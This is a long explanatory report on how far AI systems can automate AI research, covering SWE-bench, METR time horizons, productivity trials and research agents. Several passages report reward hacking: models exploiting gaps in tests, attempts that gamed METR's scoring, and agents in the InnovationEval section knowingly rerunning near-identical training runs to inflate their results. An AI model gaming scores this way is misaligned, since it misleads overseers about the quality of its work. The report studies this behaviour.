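In one common version of step 5, the algorithm subtracts the group's average grade from each attempt's grade. If two out of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them. Step 1 matters because a model that solves a task 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, while one that solves it 25% of the time has about a 90% chance.

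The model learns whatever the tests measure, including how to exploit their gaps, and gets no reward for qualities they miss, such as maintainability. Erdil and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning tended to make models very good at the tasks they practised but not at different ones. They attribute this to the narrow range of training tasks and expect richer tasks to help. AI already helps make these tasks. Mechanize says in *What working at Mechanize is like* that its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents, because people write code too slowly.

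Choosing a research direction has only some of these advantages. The table compares it with coding and with legal argument, which is also mostly desk work.

| | Coding | Choosing a research direction | Writing legal arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking | Tests often take seconds or minutes | Experiments give slow, noisy answers | Courts rule on few arguments, often months later |
| Examples | Huge amounts of public code | Many papers, but few records of rejected ideas | Many published judgments, but private client files |
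| Cheap repetition | Yes | Only for small experiments | Cheap to write, expensive to test |
| Digital setting | Entirely | Almost entirely | Mostly, apart from meetings and hearings |
| Developers' interest | Very strong | Very strong | Mainly as a source of revenue |

Most people would say that choosing research directions for a leading AI company is harder than writing routine legal arguments. If Premise 2 is right, AI should then master the legal work first. Judged by these features, the two tasks are fairly close in difficulty for AI, and it might master the research first because developers are more interested in it. By the same features, AI should master coding well before either, although people need years to learn it.

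This list is also a rule of thumb that nobody has tested on a fair sample of tasks. Developers can change how a task scores on it, for example by paying lawyers to grade thousands of arguments.

A task can be easy to check and still be hard for AI. An analyst at Redwood Research ran much the same agent system on two large software projects and a hard AI research task, all of them easy and cheap to check. On the software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work by human standards. On the research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. That task was to improve something already well optimised, so it depended on good ideas, but the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments. These are one person's estimates from a few projects, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that agents make much more progress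 when they can succeed by correcting their mistakes than when they don't know what to try.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for lateness

A few months after predicting that AI would learn the reasoning parts of research early, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers. They argue that most of a researcher's job requires abilities other than abstract reasoning: agency (pursuing a goal through many steps and adapting when plans fail), multimodal skill (working with images and screens as well as text), and coherence over long projects. An AI system with all these abilities, they say, could do most other jobs too.

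For the first premise, they went through 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists. They judged that reasoning alone, which for them includes coding and writing reports, was enough for only six. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures, was among those six. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required physical presence or complex use of a computer.

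Erdil supported the second premise in the podcast, saying that models had improved enormously at mathematics in five years but nowhere near as much at agency. Moravec's reasoning may explain the difference. People aren't impressed by the ability to carry out a simple plan and change it when something goes wrong, because nearly everyone has it, but evolution may have refined this ability over a very long time. Barnett had tried using Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, for routine tasks, but it kept going back to the same content or got stuck because it couldn't identify the button for the next page.

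As for the third premise, Erdil told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that people imagine jobs as simpler than they are. Travel agents, for example, spend only a small part of their time booking flights. In the same interview, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one major ability for roughly every thousandfold increase in training computation. He thought computation could grow perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before its cost became a sizeable share of world output. At that rate, scaling would add about one more major ability, and he had named three that might be missing. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

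Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI system could download an unfamiliar new game and play it to the end. Erdil had already conceded that some of his earlier forecasts, including on mathematics, were too cautious.

The weakest part of the argument is the choice of medical scientists. At least three of the eight tasks that failed the reasoning test are manual: handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory instruments. AI researchers do nothing comparable, but they do have to plan and direct studies, which also failed the test. The claim that research takes more than reasoning still holds, but AI research requires fewer additional skills than medical research does.

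Critics have also replied that research tolerates mistakes better than many jobs do. A laboratory can benefit from an AI system that has one excellent idea and 99 bad ones, as long as the laboratory has the resources to identify the good one, whereas a hospital couldn't employ a surgeon who failed that often. Critics add that AI researchers are very well paid and that few laws require a human to do their work. The high pay and the scarcity of such laws explain why companies would automate AI research as soon as they could, but not why AI would acquire the necessary skills early.

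A more serious reply is that agency may not be a single skill. If agents learn it separately in each kind of work, a system could have the agency that AI research needs without being able to do a travel agent's job. Redwood Research's software projects are some evidence for this. Less than a year after Barnett watched Operator get stuck on a web page, agents kept making progress on projects that would have taken people months. Erdil had a partial answer, telling Patel that success in a narrow environment, such as the game *StarCraft*, is very different from general agency. That's a good reason not to expect the same agents to handle every office job. But AI research takes place largely in the same environment as software engineering, so it may not require general agency either.

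Even if agency is a single skill, the third premise doesn't put research last. Suppose bookkeeping and AI research both require agency, and agency is the last skill AI acquires. AI would then be unable to do either task until it acquired agency, and able to do both once it had. Research would come later only if it required something that bookkeeping doesn't.

Research taste may be that extra requirement. Redwood Research found in early 2026 that AI systems had poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that these were improving much more slowly than their ability to act as agents. At that pace, AI would need at least several years to use expensive experiments as well as the best human researchers do. Taste also seemed to transfer badly between fields, so training on code wouldn't necessarily supply it. Taste supports the late-task argument better than the skills Erdil and Barnett list,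 but only for full automation, not for labour uplift. Redwood also notes that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a great deal.

But lawyers and managers also make decisions that nobody can grade quickly. If AI is slow to learn that kind of judgement, it will also be slow to master many of their jobs, and it won't necessarily master AI research after them.

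## How well AI systems do software engineering

AI should master software engineering late if it learns tasks in the human order of difficulty, but early if automatic checks and plentiful examples matter more. Researchers have measured this work more than any other part of AI research because a computer can grade so much of it. In 2023, the best model could fix about one in fifty real bugs. By November 2026, models were completing about half of the programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. But most of these measurements rely on the tasks that are easiest to grade, which are a biased sample of what engineers do.

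### Turning a bug report into a test

Early coding benchmarks mostly set self-contained problems that a model could solve in a few lines. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, wanted something closer to an engineer's job, which often means finding a fault in a large program that other people wrote. They took their problems from GitHub, where users describe bugs or request features in "issues" and programmers offer changes to the code in "pull requests". The conversion works like this:

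1. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python.
2. They kept the ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and had been good enough for the maintainers to merge into the project.
3. They restored each project to its state before the fix, added only the new tests, and ran them. Then they added the fix and ran the tests again. They kept the problem if at least one test went from failing to passing.
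4. A model receives the text of the issue and the old code, and has to write its own fix.
5. A computer applies the model's fix and runs the tests. The model succeeds only if every test passes, including tests of features that worked before.

This left 2,294 problems. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The human fixes changed 33 lines on average, so a large part of the work is finding which lines to change.

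The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It could not read a whole project at once, so a search program chose which files to show it. In almost half of the problems, one common setting of that program missed every file that needed changing. But Claude 2 was bad at repairing code even when it had the right files. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly those files, it resolved 4.8% of the issues, and cutting the files down to the code around the necessary changes raised this only to 5.9%.

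Some of the problems in the original benchmark were unfair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists vague descriptions, complicated installation and overly specific tests among the benchmark's faults. For example, a test might require an error message with wording that wasn't in the issue, and fail a model that had fixed the bug. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified, which most developers then adopted.

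The fixes are also public, so a model might have memorised them. Jimenez and colleagues checked this by comparing issues from before and after the start of 2023, and most models did about equally well on both. This suggests that the models of 2023 did not rely much on memorised fixes, but the training data of later models could include more material from the same projects.

In August 2025, a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 75%, up from about 64% in the spring. The length of programming task that models can handle has grown roughly tenfold since then, so a benchmark of 33-line fixes has little left to measure in late 2026, apart from the unfair problems that remain.

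Its successors are harder in different ways. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 issues in seven programming languages, which tests whether a model's skill extends beyond Python. The project also released 4,723 problems for developers to use in reinforcement learning. Coding benchmarks don't stay hard for long, largely because once someone has worked out how to grade a kind of problem automatically, developers can train on thousands of similar ones. More demanding tests use longer tasks, or tasks that come directly from people's jobs, and AI agents are still far from solving all of them.

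### Code that passes the tests

A fix can pass every test and still be unacceptable to maintainers, for example because it copies code instead of reusing an existing function or ignores the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. At that rate, a system that scored 75% on SWE-bench would fix about 37% of issues well enough for the project to use its code unchanged.

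The lower figure is a better guide to what a model could do unsupervised. It understates what a model could do with a reviewer, since human programmers also revise their pull requests after criticism, and an agent can easily act on a comment such as "use the existing function".

How much this matters to AI research depends on the code. Researchers write many scripts to run one experiment and never open them again, so clumsy code does little harm if it gives the right result. But the software that runs a company's training jobs has to last for years while dozens of people change it. Because tests don't measure maintainability, reinforcement learning based on them prepares a model much better for writing the scripts than for working on this software.

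### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A score of 75% is meaningful only in relation to the benchmark it came from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general measure, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The paper came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR explains how it measures horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

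METR first assembles tasks that a computer can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then hires skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid extra for speed or success, and people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of two and eight hours, that is √(2 × 8), or four hours. One slow person affects the geometric mean less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

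Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that gamed the scoring, and correct the scores. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *t* is the time a task takes people, *p(t)* is the agent's predicted chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

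For example, tdo gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. For *p* to be 0.8, the exponent must be −ln 4, or about −1.39, so *β* is 1.39 / 2.45, or 0.57. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that its 99% horizon is only about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, since measuring them well would require very many very short tasks.

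A 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

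Horizons have grown rapidly, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

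METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. By late 2026, METR's estimated doubling time still corresponded to tenfold growth a year, so that slowdown had not yet come. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several other measures of AI capability after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to verify.

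### How uncertain the horizons are

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, or about 3.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the interval covers about thirteen months of progress. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do several of METR's hardest tasks. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Without enough failures on long tasks, METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate falls.

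METR had tried to prevent this by enlarging its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks the new suite was nearly saturated too. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks at individual tasks instead of the curve. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The sample is small and Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but the counts show a large change in capability and don't depend on the exact 12-hour estimate.

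The human timings are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in them. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That estimate could be further off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but the available data don't show whether it did.

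Because the trend is steady, these errors have a limited effect on forecasts. A 2.3-fold error is about 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

METR's curve assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions this assumption. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model within that range would have lengthened its horizon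 a lot, but recent models passed the range some time ago.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new, harder set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Publicly available models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

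Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, describes the new horizon as about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. The 27-hour figure also deserves at least as much caution as the earlier ones because, as Faisal notes, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. People rarely agree to spend several days on a test, and those who do are expensive.

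METR also included work that no computer can score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task probably draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

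Models are getting better at this work too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". But there are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving. Faisal reports that METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

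These results fit the view that AI learns a task early when a computer can check the work. Designing a useful evaluation takes far less code than many of the tasks that models completed, but the models lacked a sense of which questions would be informative. This counts against the idea that programming itself will hold back the automation of AI research. It doesn't show how long a lack of judgement could delay it.

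The 27 hours isn't directly comparable with the earlier horizons, because it comes from different tasks and a model's horizon depends on which tasks it attempts. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and growth from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, more than twice what METR found. This would wrongly suggest that the pace of progress had suddenly halved. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones that take people equally long, the same model will have a shorter horizon on the new set. Changing from measured to estimated human times can also shift the result in either direction. Even the modest revision of January 2026 moved some models' horizons, which METR attributes mainly to the changed tasks and random variation between runs.

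To join two sets properly, METR would have to run the same models on both and work out how the horizons correspond. Without this, a growth rate is meaningful only within one set. The same problem affects Cotra's forecasts. In January Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March raised this to more than 100. Both forecasts were about tasks like those in the old suite, so the new figure of 27 hours doesn't confirm the first or refute the second.

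### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR warns against using its graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often do. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and already knowing the code. METR therefore compares its timings to those of a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who has worked on the project for years. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

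Better evidence on realistic tasks appeared in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do on work from its own staff. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. This software has to be very fast and fit into a large existing system.

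A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap seems to be wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes inside Google. The horizons implied by METR's graph are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

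Naam's comparison has some problems. Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. Critics have also objected that some real tasks may be impossible to do as described. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be very short even if it were excellent at engineering. Employees may also give agents their awkward jobs and do simple ones themselves, or the reverse.

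Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, and OpenAI says its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The delay this gap implies depends on how fast the gap is changing. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months too, a 33-fold difference would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap roughly tripled between June and the autumn, which would make the delay longer, but this finding is based on a few months of data from two companies.

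Results are similar for other office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. What makes real work hard for AI is therefore not specific to programming, and it gives no reason to expect AI to master software engineering later than other office jobs.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

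People can also use AI without handing over the whole task. The best-known result on this comes from a 2025 randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and for each one METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them about 20%.

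Random assignment matters because developers who choose when to use AI may use it for their easiest tasks, which would make it look better than it is. The trial was also a hard test for AI because the developers knew their code extremely well. The same models might have saved time for a newcomer, who would otherwise have had to read hundreds of files first. The error in the developers' own estimates remains the most relevant finding, since many later claims about AI's effect on productivity also rely on people's estimates of how much time it saved them.

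METR repeated the experiment with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up, but METR no longer trusts the method to measure how large it is. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

Keeping back tasks where AI helps makes the measured effect too small, possibly by a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour each but does nothing for the rest. Over all ten, the total falls from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer keeps back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the total for the remaining six falls only from 24 hours to 21, a saving of 12.5%.

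Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of productivity. A developer who supervises three agents on three tasks for four hours finishes three tasks in the time that one used to take. But if the developer reports four hours for each task, AI appears to have saved no time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another design that avoids both problems. Everyone works on the same task, so nobody can withhold tasks where AI helps most. METR randomly assigned participants to either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

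This compares a newer model with an older one, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. It also covers only one task, and AI should do particularly well on it because participants could check their score by timing the script. But together with the follow-up trial, it suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 was due more to the models of that period than to a lasting limit on how much AI can help expert programmers.

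### Building and maintaining large programs

Agents have now built programs much larger than anything in METR's suite. Cotra cites a web browser, a port of the game *SimCity*, and a C compiler. Each would take one person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than most people had expected, and better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Cotra concluded in March 2026 that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. Redwood Research's projects, on which agents did months of useful work, also support this conclusion.

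Cotra suggests that very long programming tasks may not be much harder than moderately long ones. A programmer who is debugging one failing test can't usefully share the work, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month's work divides fairly well, and the programmer may benefit from writing a design document and splitting the job into pieces. If most big projects are collections of smaller ones, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some managing the others.

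She doubts this will work completely. Human teams do better when everyone understands the whole project, and splitting six months of work into parts that people can do without that understanding could itself take two months. But agents can write far more documentation than human teams do, because they cost little and can keep doing tedious work.

All three of Cotra's examples have unusually clear goals. Programmers have written C compilers for half a century, the language has a published standard, and an agent can compile a program and see whether it runs correctly. When an agent ports a game, the original defines what the new version should do. Few companies can describe the software they want so exactly. Brooks counted specification among the essential difficulties of software, and in these projects people had done most of that work before the agents began.

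Maintenance requires different skills. An engineer who takes over a program has to work out why earlier programmers made certain choices, add features that nobody planned for, and avoid breaking things that other people rely on. A bad decision may cause no trouble until a year later, when no test can connect it to the original change. In the maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench fixes and OpenAI's results on inference code, which both concern changes to large existing systems, agents did much worse than their success with compilers would suggest. Neither result covers how well agents maintain the same program for years, since capable agents haven't existed that long.

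## How well AI systems do the rest of AI research

AI agents now do much of the non-coding work in AI research well when a program can score the outcome. Without such a score, they can still run experiments, but they have trouble judging which ones are worth running and whether the results answer the question.

### Tests that a program can score

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts given the same amount of time on seven machine learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, a summary of the study, reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They made some progress in 82% of them and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

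Agents did better than the experts for the first two hours and then fell behind, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. They could try solutions quickly, but people made better use of extra time. By November 2026, models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's newer coding and optimisation tasks, so that advantage has shrunk or disappeared. METR's Charles Foster told Transformer that RE-Bench was only "an early warning sign", because its problems are self-contained and easy to check.

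Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) collects results from several other tests. The table gives four of them, along with PaperBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI can replicate research papers.

| Test | What the agent does | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past Kaggle competitions, in which people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset | Medals in 16.9% (October 2024), then 64.4% (February 2026) | In a large competition, bronze requires a place in the top tenth |
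| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Runs a published paper's code and answers questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024), then 95.5% (December 2025) | The published results are the standard |
| PaperBench | Writes the code for 20 published papers from scratch | 21% (April 2025) | Machine learning PhDs scored 41% on three of the papers |
| Anthropic's training test | Makes a small language model train faster on an ordinary processor | 2.9 times faster (May 2025), then 52 times (April 2026) | A person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster |
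| PostTrainBench | Improves small language models through further training | 25–28% (April 2026) | 51% for the versions that AI companies' own researchers trained |

PaperBench is much harder than CORE-Bench because papers leave out many details that their code contains. OpenAI graded agents' attempts with checklists it wrote with the papers' authors, so an agent could earn credit for replicating part of a paper.

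In all of these tests, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Epoch AI warns that forecasters who rely on such scores risk "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

### Speed contests in training small models

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as fast as they can. One version judges the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, by how many training steps it needs to reach that loss. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports the results of 153 attempts at this version by agents using 18 models, with no human help.

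The starting recipe takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 after 811 experiments over 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. It had closed only 41% after the first 24 hours, so unlike the agents of 2024, it kept making progress long after the first few hours.

The number of experiments explains only part of the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments and closed 36% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 ran 292 and closed 54%. The comparison is rough, because the agents ran on different software and some could run only one experiment at a time. Still, it suggests that choosing experiments well matters even when each one uses few resources.

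### Agents that write whole papers

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results. It can start from a code template that people provide for a particular topic, or without one. One of The AI Scientist's papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

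According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the system's developers had submitted three papers to the workshop in 2025, and only one scored above the acceptance threshold. This was a modest success, since three average submissions would have produced about two acceptances.

Peer review is an unreliable test of research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Ha (2026) avoided this problem in *The Agentic Scientist* by submitting only one paper, which a conference on artificial life accepted, but people had worked on it with the AI agents.

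The strongest results come from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues gave agents 107 problems from recent papers at leading conferences. For each problem, the agents set up the best existing methods for comparison, formed new hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a paper. They beat the best human result in 86 cases. The average improvement was 25%.

Google's team checked these papers more carefully than most, which makes the scores fairly credible. They reran the code, looked for cheating, compared the methods in the papers with the code, and confirmed that all 1,814 references existed. However, the agents started from problems that other researchers had already found worth solving and knew how to measure. Improving on a published result is also easier than producing the first good one.

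Two AI reviewers rated the papers higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences, but this is weak evidence of quality. One of the reviewers was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes can't be trusted on its own.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger, twelve-week experiment with 936 agents. Thirty-five human laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work, and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

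### Grading by researchers who know the problem

Kirgis and colleagues tried to test original research more directly. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for their central research questions, gave each question to an agent, and had the same researchers grade the agent's paper. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Since neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training.

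Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for graphics chips. The researchers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, but otherwise the agents worked alone. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven people who answered a survey question beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

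The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. One grader called the experimental choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying only a few.

The agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results, and settled for less interesting ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had more than a hundred hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

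The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a human researcher might have redesigned the experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Their choice of agent software probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions with OpenAI's own software. A more serious limitation is that the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research.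 Anthropic and OpenAI have also both released stronger models since then.

### Rediscovering a method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents get a clear score but must find the method themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came out too recently for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have seen it in training. Each agent got a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

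Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training down. Over the same amount of time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier methods.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Owen and Bye found that the agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating runs works because the loss varies randomly between them. If its standard deviation is 0.002, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will on average have a loss about 0.0037 below the method's mean.

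Kirgis and colleagues found no such cheating in their experiment, and saw agents abandon attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. This may be because the agents had no single score to maximize. If so, a score makes research easier to automate but also gives agents something to exploit, so people have to spend time checking the work.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 didn't match the SDPO paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper. Neither did Fable 5 when it had the paper's text. This is a reason to doubt that AI has mastered the engineering side of research and lacks only ideas. Putting an idea into practice involves many small decisions about what to adjust and when to stop, and Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after a few bad results. But InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models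 would have a year earlier.

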